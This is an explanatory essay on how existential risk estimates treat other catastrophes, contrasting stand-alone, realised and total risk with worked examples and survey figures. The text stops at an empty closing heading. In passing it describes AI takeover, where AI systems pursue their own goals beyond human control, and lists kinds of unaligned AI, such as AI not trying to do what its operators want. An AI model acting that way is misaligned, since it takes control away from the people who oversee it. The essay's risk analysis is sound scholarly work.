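# Existential risk estimates and the assumption that no other catastrophe occurs

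## What an existential risk estimate says, and where other catastrophes enter

An existential risk estimate is the probability that humanity will die out, or permanently lose most of its potential, from a given cause by a given date. People usually estimate the risk from one danger at a time, such as artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change or asteroid impacts. The best-known estimates are probably those of the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the total risk for the coming century at about one in six, including one in ten for unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. Ord meant these numbers to give only the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork in them.

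Whether existential risk estimates can be compared or added depends on what each estimator assumed about other catastrophes, which many leave unstated. Someone who estimates the risk from pandemics by 2100 may have assumed that nothing else causes an existential catastrophe before then, or may have allowed for the chance that AI or a nuclear war kills everyone in 2045, so that no later pandemic could. The first approach makes the *no-other-catastrophe assumption*, which means estimating a single risk as if no other catastrophe occurred during the period. Rozendal (2019) remarked in *Eight high-level uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people often discuss existential risk as a percentage over a century "conditional on no other catastrophic events".

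### Outcome, cause and horizon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense in 2002. His later definition covers threats of an early end to intelligent life that began on Earth, or of lasting, drastic damage to its prospects of developing well. Ord's definition is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes both and suggests amending Ord's to "the vast majority" of that potential, since Ord also counts cases where a little of it survives. Here, an *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and an *existential risk* is the chance of one. Writers mix up the two terms often enough to cause trouble. One model of pandemics arising from laboratory research gave each pandemic a one in ten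 thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", and later reviewers had to work out whether that meant a chance of extinction or a chance of creating a risk of extinction.

Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives three cases that seem about as bad but leave people alive. A nuclear war or a pandemic could reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime could use new technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Extreme climate change could permanently and massively cut the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves also points out that the heat death of the universe will eventually cause extinction anyway, so only premature extinction is a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions.

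*Global catastrophe* is a much looser term that includes less severe events, and it has no agreed threshold. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of a tenth of the world's population. Forecasters consider such a catastrophe much more likely than extinction. In the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated the risks from a range of dangers up to 2100. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Mistaking the catastrophe figure for the extinction figure would overstate the experts' estimate of extinction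 risk about threefold and the superforecasters' ninefold.

Even careful work can easily conflate existential risk with extinction risk. Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI is for existential catastrophe, which includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes it as a likelihood of extinction, having said at the outset that the review would use "existential risk" and extinction risk interchangeably. Beard, Rowe and Fox, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, found that some of the studies they reviewed assess extinction, others assess civilisational collapse or a global catastrophe, and some do not specify a severity.

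Estimators need to define the cause as carefully as the outcome. "AI risk" can mean that people use AI to fight more destructive wars, that AI speeds up dangerous biological research, or that people lose control of a very capable system. If a terrorist group designs a pathogen with an AI model's help, one estimator will count the result under AI and another under pandemics. A third may count it under both, and adding the two risks then counts the same deaths twice.

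An estimate also has a *horizon*, the date or period it covers. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, at 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. These figures all express one opinion, but without its date the 12% could look alarming beside someone else's 2030 figure. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, gave estimates for two horizons when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. A steady 4% a year would come to only 11.5% over three years, so his estimates imply that he expects the risk to rise to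 roughly 6% a year in the second and third years if the first passes safely.

For slow disasters, an estimate must also specify what has to happen by the end of the period it covers. Ord dates a catastrophe by its point of no return. If emissions this century make it unavoidable that the planet will become uninhabitable in the next, the catastrophe counts toward this century's risk.

### A catastrophe that can happen only once

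Most risks that people estimate can recur. A town can flood in 2030 and again in 2040, so someone estimating flood risk can treat each source of flooding more or less separately and add up the expected number of floods. Global catastrophes can also recur. The influenza of 1918 killed at least 17 million people, which puts it above the ten-million-death threshold for a global catastrophe, and the Second World War passed that threshold again a generation later.

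Once an existential catastrophe has happened, a later one can destroy little or nothing more. This is obvious for extinction. People living under a permanent world dictatorship could still die out, but by definition the dictatorship would already have cost humanity most of its potential, so their extinction would add little to the loss. The definition is awkward to apply, however, because, as Greaves notes, if the loss must really be permanent, nobody living just after such a takeover could be certain that it was an existential catastrophe. If the regime fell after eighty years, the takeover would not have been one, and the remaining risks would still lie ahead.

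An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so an early one prevents a later one. Statisticians who study mortality call the possible causes of such an event *competing risks*. A person who dies of a heart attack at sixty cannot die of cancer at seventy, however likely the cancer was.

In a comment under Rozendal's post, a reader uses deliberately extreme figures to show how this affects the numbers. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a biological existential catastrophe before 2030 and, if humanity gets through that period, a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe between 2030 and 2050.

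In a hypothetical set of 100 possible futures, 90 of them have a biological existential catastrophe before 2030. AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2050 in nine tenths of the remaining ten, which is nine futures. Humanity therefore suffers an existential catastrophe in 99 of the 100 futures.

This small story contains three different kinds of figure, and each of them could appear in print as "the risk from AI" or "the risk by 2050":

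- The *stand-alone risk* is the probability that one source would cause a catastrophe by a given date if no other source could. It is 90% for biology and 90% for AI.
- The *realised risk* is the probability that one source is the one that actually causes the catastrophe, with all the others present. It is 90% for biology and 9% for AI.
- The *total risk* is the probability that at least one source causes an existential catastrophe by a given date. It is 99%.

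The two realised risks add up to the total, since each ruined future has one cause. Adding the two stand-alone risks gives 180%, which cannot be a probability.

The realised risks are 90% for biology and 9% for AI because the biology period comes first, not because biology is ten times as dangerous. If the AI period came first, the realised risks would swap and the stand-alone risks would stay the same. AI is equally dangerous in either order, but in the original order a biological catastrophe has usually left nothing for AI to destroy.

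The comment gives AI's 90% as a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event given that another has, or has not, happened. Treating it as AI's stand-alone risk requires an unstated assumption that the two dangers are *independent*, meaning that learning whether one happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. If they are independent, the chance of an AI catastrophe given that humanity survived to 2030 is the same as in a world where no biological catastrophe was ever possible. If they are not, the two chances can differ. Perhaps the futures in which humanity survives the biological danger are mostly those with competent governments, which would handle AI better too.

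### Small risks and large ones

The distinction can become negligible when the numbers are less extreme. Like the example, the table assumes two independent sources of risk, one acting entirely before the other, but it varies the stand-alone risk of each.

| Stand-alone risk of each source | Realised risk, earlier source | Realised risk, later source | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.99% | 1.99% |
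| 10% | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 99% |

In the first row, it hardly matters whether an estimate refers to stand-alone or realised risk. The two differ by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point, and the total is very nearly the sum of the stand-alone risks. No one can estimate the chance of human extinction that precisely. If the median superforecaster of 2022 was right about a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes together, the order in which catastrophes might occur makes almost no difference. Rozendal similarly argued that even a 10% chance of climate change bringing catastrophe before 2050 would reduce the risk from AI after 2050 by only a tenth.

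That was a fair remark in 2019, but a tenth is small only because 10% is small, and some current AI estimates are well above 10%. In the first of three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, reproduced in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano thought a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers simply built AI in the fastest and easiest way, but hoped for much better odds and stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion with no quantitative model behind it. Soon afterwards, Christiano told an interviewer that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano's written figure two months earlier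 had been 4%.

A takeover, in Christiano's sense, is a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and have the kind of control over events that humans have today, and no person can stop them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but the definition does not require it. Some takeovers may not be existential catastrophes, since Greaves allows that a successor to humanity might itself create a great deal of value, in which case most of what mattered would not be lost. The discussion here assumes, however, that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

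The effect on Christiano's own figure is then negligible, so it hardly matters which kind of risk he meant. Ord's estimates for everything except AI total roughly 7% over a century, or about 0.2% over three years if the risk is spread evenly. A stand-alone AI risk of 50% over those three years would therefore correspond to a realised risk of at least 49.9%.

The chance of losing control of AI within the three years lowers the realised risk of every later catastrophe. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is one in thirty. Assume, for simplicity, that this is a stand-alone risk, that all of it falls after the three years, and that it is independent of AI. A 15% chance of losing control of AI first then lowers the realised pandemic risk to about one in thirty-five, and a 50% chance lowers it to one in sixty, though pathogens and laboratories would be just as dangerous. An analyst who puts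 the chance at 50% and reports realised risks without saying so will publish a pandemic figure half the size of a colleague's stand-alone figure, even if the two agree on every fact about pandemics. Someone comparing the figures would naturally conclude that the analysts disagree about biology.

Avoiding that sort of confusion takes several steps, in order. The first is to define "no other catastrophe", which could exclude only other existential catastrophes or also a nuclear war that most people survive. The second is to decide whether to adopt the assumption, and for which risks. The third is to identify which convention each published figure uses, because a figure can't be converted to the other convention until its own is known. After conversion, the separate risks can be combined into a total that allows for the ways they affect one another. The last step is to compare the risks and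 decide which one to spend effort on reducing.

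## What "no other catastrophe occurs" can mean

Suppose a biologist estimates the risk from engineered pandemics by 2100 and adds that the figure assumes no other catastrophe. That could mean any of three things, where "destroy" is short for causing any existential catastrophe:

- *No earlier catastrophe*: nothing else has destroyed humanity before the moment when a pandemic might.
- *No other catastrophe in the whole period*: nothing else destroys humanity at any time before 2100.
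- *Other causes removed*: AI, nuclear war and every other danger lack the power to destroy humanity, and the rest of the world is as it would have been.

A biologist estimating the risk from pandemics may assume that no other catastrophe happens first, or that none happens in the whole period. Either way, the biologist discards the possible futures that violate the assumption, and the estimate is the share of the remaining futures in which a pandemic destroys humanity. If the biologist instead assumes that the other causes are removed, the biologist keeps every future but imagines changing each one so that only a pandemic could destroy humanity, then counts those in which one does.

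Medical statisticians face the same choice. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, examine it using a trial of estrogen therapy in prostate cancer patients, some of whom die of heart disease first. They distinguish the risk of dying of prostate cancer if all other deaths could be eliminated from the rate of prostate cancer deaths among patients who are still alive. Only the rate describes a group that a doctor could count, because the risk is defined for a hypothetical world without other deaths.

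### Two equal risks over the same period

Sorting and removing can give different answers even when the risks are independent. For example, two independent sources, A and B, could each have a stand-alone risk of 90%, spread in the same way over the same eighty years.

Out of 1,000 possible futures, neither source strikes in 10, since a tenth of a tenth is a hundredth. A or B destroys humanity in the other 990. Because A and B are alike, each strikes first in half of those, or 495, so the realised risk of each is 49.5%.

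If B is removed, A destroys humanity in 900 of the 1,000 futures, or 90%. These are the 495 in which A struck first and the 405 in which B struck first but A would have struck later.

If we keep only the futures in which B does not destroy humanity at any time in the period, 505 remain: the 495 that A destroyed and the 10 that nothing destroyed. A's share is 98%, although A is no more dangerous than before. This selection distorts A's share because humanity can be destroyed only once. If A strikes first, B cannot destroy humanity later, so the group includes every future that A destroyed first but leaves out all 495 that B destroyed, including 90 in which A would never have struck.

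Assuming no *earlier* catastrophe is harder to define, because a future in which B strikes in 2060 and A never does has no moment "before A" to check. Excluding all such futures gives 98% again. The assumption makes better sense when applied one year at a time, to the probability that A strikes during a given year if humanity reaches the start of that year intact. For a steady risk of 90% over eighty years, that probability is about 2.8%, whether or not B exists, because A and B are independent. Compounded over eighty years, it gives 90%, the same figure as removing B.

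### A war that raises both risks

Independence is a convenient but often poor assumption. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war that humanity would survive. Without the war, A and B each have a 5% chance of occurring. The war raises A's chance to 30% and B's to 40%, perhaps because governments cut corners on AI safety and revive biological weapons programmes. A and B are otherwise independent.

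Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 futures include the war and 800 do not. If B is removed, A occurs in 60 of the war futures and 40 of the peaceful ones, so its stand-alone risk is 10%. If A is removed instead, B occurs in 80 of the war futures and 40 of the peaceful ones, so its stand-alone risk is 12%.

Next, we set aside the 120 futures in which B would have struck. Of the 880 that remain, 120 have the war and 760 do not. A strikes in 36 of the war futures and 38 of the peaceful ones, or 74 out of 880 (8.4%).

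The two probabilities of A, 10% and 8.4%, differ because war makes both A and B more likely. Learning that B would not have struck is evidence of peace, so it lowers the probability of war from 20% to 13.6% and the probability of A from 10% to 8.4%. Removing B leaves the probability of war at 20% and the probability of A at 10%, because B would then be absent in both war and peace.

Nobody could observe whether B *would* have struck in a future that A had already destroyed, so if futures are sorted by what actually happens, the estimate of A's risk depends on which danger comes first. If all of B's danger comes before A's, the estimate is 8.4%. If A's danger comes first, there is no earlier catastrophe to exclude, and the estimate is 10%. With that same order, excluding futures in which B happens at any point in the period gives 11%, because B happens in 94 of 1,000 futures and A destroys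 humanity in 100 of the other 906.

| Assumption about B when estimating A | Two equal 90% risks | War example, B's danger first | War example, A's danger first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier catastrophe | 90% | 8.4% | 10% |
| None in the whole period | 98% | 8.4% | 11% |
| B removed | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Only removing B gives A the same figure whichever danger comes first.

### The reading that most estimators seem to intend

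Estimators seldom say which of these they mean. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book, the forecaster Eli Lifland put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at 35%. He wrote in a footnote that this estimate assumes "no other catastrophes", and that he thought estimates of other risks often do too.

Lifland reached 35% by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

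- By 2100 it will be possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, act on its plans and outdo people at tasks that matter for gaining power (80%).
- There will be strong incentives to build and deploy it (85%).
- Building a version that does not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building one that does but looks attractive to deploy (75%).
- Some deployed systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (90%).
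- They will permanently disempower humanity (80%).
- That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Lifland seems to have imagined a world in which catastrophes such as a pandemic or a nuclear war did not interfere, and asked what AI would do there. This is close to removing the other causes. No step in the estimate sorts futures by whether such a catastrophe happened.

Removing the other causes also fits what people want to learn from such a figure. If the assumption literally meant that no other catastrophe occurs at any point in the period, A's figure in the example of equal risks would rise from 90% to 98% as B went from harmless to very dangerous. But a biologist would hardly raise an estimate of pandemic risk just because AI had become more likely to kill everyone first. Taken literally, the phrase that Rozendal reported, "conditional on no other catastrophic events", describes sorting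 futures over the whole period, but probably few people who use it mean that. Stand-alone risk is therefore the figure with the other causes removed.

Some estimators do specify an earlier catastrophe. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that includes Lifland, gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe", with individual forecasts ranging from 3% to 91.5%. APS-AI is the kind of system in Lifland's first step. Tying the condition to a milestone solves the problem of futures in which a takeover never happens, but the condition covers only the years before APS-AI arrives. If a pandemic killed everyone five years after that and before any takeover, that future would still count as one without a takeover. The 25% is therefore a stand-alone figure for the years before APS-AI and a realised one afterwards.

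Samotsvety's forecasts also give a rough idea of how much the condition matters. The group put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2100 at 81%, barring an earlier catastrophe, and the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2100 at 73%, without that condition. If the two terms meant the same thing, the forecasts would imply about a 10% chance that a catastrophe comes first, since 73 is about 90% of 81. Five members who had not been heavily involved in the effective altruism movement before joining gave 86% and 77%, which imply nearly the same chance. But the two terms are defined differently, which may explain some of the gap.

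The way people use the phrase does not settle how to treat common causes. In the war example, with B's danger first, the risk "barring an earlier catastrophe" could be 8.4% or 10%. Someone who imagines the world reaching 2060 safely and then asks about the risk from AI may well imagine a peaceful world without noticing, and so lean towards 8.4%.

### How to remove a cause

An analyst who removes a cause from an estimate needs some idea of how it would be removed. In *Gaussian process regression for survival data with competing risks*, Barrett and Coolen (2014) point out that disabling one cause of death will generally alter the others, because they share biological pathways. All the data come from people exposed to every cause at once, so the analyst has to assume that what is true of them would still be true if one cause were removed.

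Young and colleagues add that the "what if" has a clear meaning only if there is a well-defined way to bring it about. Their example is infections caught in hospital. Going home is a competing event, because a patient who has left the ward can no longer catch an infection there. One can ask how many patients would become infected if nobody ever went home, but no hospital would keep patients who had recovered, and it is hard to say what their risk would be if they stayed.

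Existential risks raise the same difficulty. A biologist estimating pandemic risk could exclude the risk from AI by imagining that developers learn to control it, that governments ban it, or that progress stalls. A ban would prevent AI from helping to design both vaccines and pathogens, so it could raise or lower the estimate. In the least disruptive version, AI arrives on the same schedule and does everything it would have done except cause an existential catastrophe. Nobody could bring about this scenario, but it gives every estimator the same world to imagine.

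In the war example, removing B means that B can no longer destroy humanity, even in wartime, but the war can still happen. A treaty that prevented the war would instead change a cause that A and B share, leaving B with a 5% risk and cutting A from 10% to 5%. Counting the treaty as "removing B" would therefore give half the correct figure for A.

### Which catastrophes count as "other"

So far, "other catastrophe" has meant another existential catastrophe, but some estimators exclude much more. The 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science "continues without major negative disruption". The 1,714 responses, combined, gave a 50% chance by 2047. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity and wrecked most chip factories would surely be a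 major disruption, though humanity might recover fully. Anyone who bases an AI risk estimate on the 2047 date has excluded such wars from the timeline, perhaps without meaning to.

The choice matters because a survivable catastrophe can postpone a later danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a war that sets AI back by decades, and that the risk from AI by 2100 is 20% without the war and 5% with it. An estimator who excludes only existential catastrophes still counts the war and gets 18.5%, while one who also excludes severe wars gets 20%. The difference is small, and much of it might disappear if the estimate ran to a later date, since the war delays some of the danger without removing it.

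A war can also make AI more dangerous. MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover this century at around 3% and thought that most of the risk comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. Lifland took this to be a claim about takeover and replied that little of his own 35% estimate depended on such a war. On that interpretation, assuming no great-power conflict would remove most of MacAskill's figure but little of Lifland's.

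Usage varies here too. Samotsvety's forecast does not define the "catastrophe" that must not come before APS-AI, and a forecaster could reasonably have included anything bad enough to stop AI from arriving by 2100. The narrow meaning, which assumes away only existential catastrophes, seems better for stand-alone risk. Survivable wars and pandemics are part of the world in which people will build AI and handle pathogens, and they affect other risks. If every specialist assumes them away, no estimate will include those effects. In the war example, A would fall from 10% to 5% and B from 12% to 5%, and anyone who later combined the two estimates could not tell from them that a war could raise both risks.

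### When one cause works through another

Besides counting an AI-assisted pandemic twice, specialists who make the no-other-catastrophe assumption can fail to count it at all.

Suppose that in 100 futures, AI destroys humanity in six without using a pathogen, a pandemic does so in two without any help from AI, and a pandemic designed with AI's help does so in three, for a total of 11. An AI specialist who excludes all pandemics estimates the risk at 6%, and a biologist who excludes every contribution from AI estimates it at 2%. Both estimates omit the three futures in which AI helped design the pandemic. If both specialists count those three, their estimates are 9% and 5%, which add up to 14%.

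The two specialists can split the 11 futures either way, as long as they both use the same split. Assigning AI-assisted pandemics to AI gives 9% for AI and 2% for pandemics, and assigning them to pandemics gives 6% and 5%. The specialists also have to use that split when they remove "the other causes". If AI-assisted pandemics count as AI risk, someone estimating AI risk removes only the pandemics that would have happened without AI's help, so AI can still act through a pathogen.

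Published AI estimates differ in which catastrophes they count. Samotsvety's 25% is for misaligned takeover only. The group also gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI is developed by 2070, which includes catastrophes without a takeover. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay written for a competition run by the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates a 12% chance of an AGI-related existential catastrophe, also assuming AGI by 2070. About half of that comes from people losing control of an AI system, and the other half from everything else, such as AI making other existential risks worse. AI-assisted pandemics fall in the second half, so a reader who prefers to count them as pandemics knows that they account for at most about six percentage points of the estimate.

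Ord's estimate of one in ten for "unaligned AI" gives no such breakdown. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the researcher Michael Aird lists several things it might include:

- AI that does not even try to do what its operators want.
- AI that tries but makes catastrophic mistakes.
- AI that faithfully serves a malicious operator.
- AI that follows the values people think they hold, when their real values are different.
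- AI that does its job as intended but has dangerous side effects, such as destabilising nuclear strategy.

Ord mostly discusses AI systems that seize control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future that AI controls. Aird could not tell whether the one-in-ten estimate covers all of these scenarios or only some, and if only some, whether Ord considered the rest negligible or did not estimate them.

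The uncertainty matters much more for the smaller risks than for AI. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. Suppose that one percentage point of his 10% figure for AI came from AI setting off a nuclear war. Counting that point under nuclear war instead would lower the AI figure to 9%, a change well within anyone's margin of error, but it would raise the nuclear war figure to 1.1%, eleven times the original.

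## Whether to make the assumption, and why to make it for every risk

Someone who has defined "another catastrophe" still has to choose between assuming that none occurs and estimating the realised risk. Cancer statisticians use both kinds of figure. In *Cancer outcomes research*, Kalager, Adami and colleagues (2021) use breast cancer as an example. A statistician can estimate how many women will be diagnosed before the age of 75, given that some will die of something else first, or how many would be diagnosed if women could not die of anything else before 75. Kalager and colleagues prefer the first figure for planning health services, but think the second may be better for comparing populations because it does not depend on how many people die of other causes.

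Published estimates of existential risk mostly serve the second purpose. Each specialist knows one danger well, and readers compare figures from several specialists. Stand-alone risk is the better default for these comparisons, but only if every specialist reports it.

### How AI can halve the risk from pandemics

Suppose that pandemics have a stand-alone risk of 10% over the next hundred years, at a constant rate, and that AI has a stand-alone risk of 50%, spread evenly over the first twenty years. Suppose also that the two risks are independent.

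If AI could not destroy humanity, a pandemic would do so in 100 of 1,000 possible futures, 21 in the first twenty years and 79 in the next eighty. If AI can also destroy humanity, a pandemic does so first in 15 futures during the first twenty years. Humanity survives those twenty years in 490 futures, and a pandemic destroys it in 40 of them over the next eighty. The realised risk from pandemics is therefore about 5.5% rather than 10%, although the viruses, laboratories and vaccines are the same in both calculations.

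| | Stand-alone risk | Realised risk, AI's danger in the first 20 years | Realised risk, AI's danger in the last 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 49.5% | 45.5% |
| Pandemics | 10% | 5.5% | 9.5% |

Suppose that an AI specialist makes the no-other-catastrophe assumption and a biologist does not. They publish estimates of 50% and 5.5%, and a reader concludes that AI is nine times as likely as a pandemic to destroy humanity. If both had made the assumption, the ratio would have been five to one. A funder might move money from pandemics to AI because of the higher ratio, even though the increase comes only from the experts' different assumptions.

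Mixed conventions can also put two non-AI risks in the wrong order. If a nuclear analyst reports a stand-alone risk of 7% and the biologist reports 5.5% after allowing for AI, nuclear war looks like the greater danger, even though the biologist's stand-alone estimate is 10%.

It would be especially odd to make the assumption for AI alone. In the first version of the example, assuming no other catastrophe raises the figure for AI by only half a percentage point, from 49.5% to 50%, but nearly doubles the figure for pandemics. The assumption matters most for dangers that would mainly arise after some large, early risk. For people who expect dangerous AI soon, most other risks fit that description. The assumption matters much less to someone who puts AI risk at 1%, because the realised pandemic risk would then be 9.9%.

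Public health officials face a similar problem when they compare countries. WHO's *Probability of dying between exact ages 30 and 70* measures premature death from cardiovascular disease, cancer, diabetes and chronic respiratory disease. It gives the percentage of 30-year-olds who would die of one of these before 70, at current death rates, if they could not die of anything else. *NCD Countdown 2030* (2020), a study in *The Lancet*, makes the same assumption so that the figure reflects only the risk from these diseases. Without this assumption, a country where many people die young of injuries or HIV/AIDS could appear to have a low risk of death from heart disease, because fewer people would live long enough to die of it.

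### What specialists gain from the assumption

A biologist who wants to report realised risk needs a forecast of every other large danger, including when it will arrive. Timing matters because, in the table, moving the danger from AI to the end of the century raises the realised pandemic risk from 5.5% to 9.5%. Few biologists are well placed to make that forecast, so most have to use someone else's.

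*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, models the risk that scientific progress will lead to engineered pandemics. In the model, the dangerous period can end early if civilisation collapses for another reason or if the economy changes dramatically, most likely because of AI. Estimating how long the period might last therefore requires forecasts from outside biology. Superforecasters' answers imply a 0.9% chance of extinction before 2100 from causes other than engineered pandemics. The median superforecaster put the chance of economic transformation at 2.75% and the median AI expert put it at 25%, a ninefold disagreement about AI that carries over into the model of pandemic risk.

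A realised figure also goes out of date whenever someone revises an estimate of another risk. If the biologist's colleagues lowered their AI estimate from 50% to 10%, the realised pandemic risk would rise from 5.5% to 9.1% without any news about pandemics. Such revisions can come quickly. Christiano's one-year figure for AI seems to have more than doubled in about two months. A stand-alone pandemic figure would have needed correcting only if the news about AI also changed how people expected AI to affect pandemics.

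This makes stand-alone figures easier to pass on. Suppose the biologist assumes a 10% AI risk and reports a realised pandemic risk of 9.1%, while an AI specialist assumes a 50% AI risk and reports a realised AI risk of 49.5%. Realised risks should add up to the total risk, but these add up to 58.6%, which matches neither the AI specialist's total of 55% nor the biologist's total of 19%. With stand-alone figures of 50% for AI and 10% for pandemics, a third person could calculate the 55% without asking either specialist about the other's subject.

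The order in which dangers arrive can also reverse their ranking by realised risk. Suppose an early danger has a stand-alone risk of 30% and a later one has 40%, and the two are again independent. Their realised risks are 30% and 28%, so the early danger appears slightly worse. But eliminating it would lower total risk by 18 percentage points, while eliminating the later one would lower it by 28. When risks are independent, eliminating the one with the larger stand-alone figure always lowers total risk more.

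### Who states the convention

Few estimators say explicitly that they assume no other catastrophe occurs. The clearest statements, such as Lifland's footnote, concern AI. Samotsvety applied a partial version of the assumption to its takeover forecast but not to its forecast of existential catastrophe from AI. Equally explicit statements about pandemics or nuclear war are hard to find.

The condition is more common in forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked people at a conference when machines would match humans, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The next questions, on who would build such machines and how good or bad the results would be, did not repeat the phrase. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* gives a forecast of human-level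 AI "conditional on no major disasters", with economic collapse and global nuclear war among its examples. Both conditions seem to exclude disasters that humanity would survive, so they are broader than the assumption needed for stand-alone risk.

If one estimate assumes that no other catastrophe occurs and another doesn't, it can be hard to tell why they disagree. The 2047 date in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* assumes no major disruption to science. Researchers who were asked instead about the automation of every occupation were not told to assume this, and their combined answers put the 50% date at 2116. The survey's organisers thought that fear of disruption could conceivably explain the gap, but so could several other differences between the questions. Fear of disruption seems unlikely to explain most of the 69-year gap, but the answers don't show how much of it it does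 explain.

### Objections

A stand-alone figure is not a forecast, which is the most obvious complaint about it. In the example, a pandemic destroys humanity in 55 futures out of 1,000, so anyone who expects 100 is mistaken. Cancer researchers have had the same argument, and according to *Non-parametric estimation of reference adjusted, standardised probabilities of all-cause death*, critics distrust measures that do not "stick to this world". But a reader who has estimates of the other risks and their timing can turn a stand-alone figure into a forecast. To turn a forecast into a stand-alone figure, the reader has to know what the estimator assumed about every other risk, and published estimates seldom include this.

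The imagined world may also make little sense. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, argue that imagining a world without competing events is "frequently impossible or scientifically uninformative". *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives the example of a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. If he had never smoked, his heart would have been protected too, whereas chemotherapy would have removed only the cancer.

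Existential risk estimators can choose the equivalent of chemotherapy, and the resulting world is not so hard to imagine. Even someone who puts AI risk at 50% thinks AI is as likely as not to leave humanity intact, and a biologist can easily imagine pandemics in a century when it does. But for some pairs of risks, as the last objection shows, it is still difficult to choose which world to imagine.

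Nobody can score a stand-alone figure directly, either. If AI takes over in 2040, no one will learn whether a pandemic would have destroyed humanity in 2070. Estimates of realised risk are only slightly easier to score. After extinction, nobody is left to score them, and if humanity survives the century, that is a single observation, which can hardly distinguish a forecast of 5.5% from one of 10%. Forecasters can learn more from events that do occur, such as laboratory leaks and smaller outbreaks, which are relevant to both kinds of estimate.

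Readers may also misuse the figures by adding them up. In the example, 50% and 10% add up to 60%, but the total risk is 55%. A reader who treats the figures as shares of a total will attribute a sixth of the danger to pandemics, which cause only a tenth of the catastrophes. The remedy is to label the figures as stand-alone risks and, where possible, to publish the total beside them.

Dropping the assumption would not prevent such mistakes. Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that each of various calamities would kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade. Its figures include 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic and 10% for AI. The categories overlap, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. One forecaster was still unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI row. Another noticed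 that the probabilities added up to about one. This sum is the expected number of categories in which such a calamity occurs, but a hasty reader could take it to mean that a calamity is almost certain.

The strongest objection concerns risks that depend heavily on AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that very advanced AI could reduce most other existential risks, so a biologist who imagines a century without AI may leave out the best protection against pandemics. Assuming only that AI can't cause an existential catastrophe avoids this problem, but it is less convenient because the biologist still has to forecast how AI will affect medicine and weapons.

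Sometimes even that instruction is too vague. Suppose that in half of all futures AI is safe and ends the danger from pandemics after twenty years, while in the other half it would take over during those twenty years. To estimate the stand-alone risk from pandemics, the biologist must imagine what AI does in the second half instead of taking over. If it also ends the danger after twenty years, the pandemic risk over the century is about 2%. If it offers no protection, the risk is about 6%. Two biologists who agree on all the facts and both make the assumption could publish figures that differ threefold.

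The second version seems closer to the purpose of the assumption, because the first adds a benefit as well as removing a danger. But reasonable people could choose differently, and the realised risk, 1.5%, does not depend on the choice. When two risks are this closely connected, an estimator should both describe the imagined world in a sentence or two and give the realised risk. The problem is much smaller for asteroids, or for pandemics in a world where AI changes medicine only modestly.

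### Which figure suits which purpose

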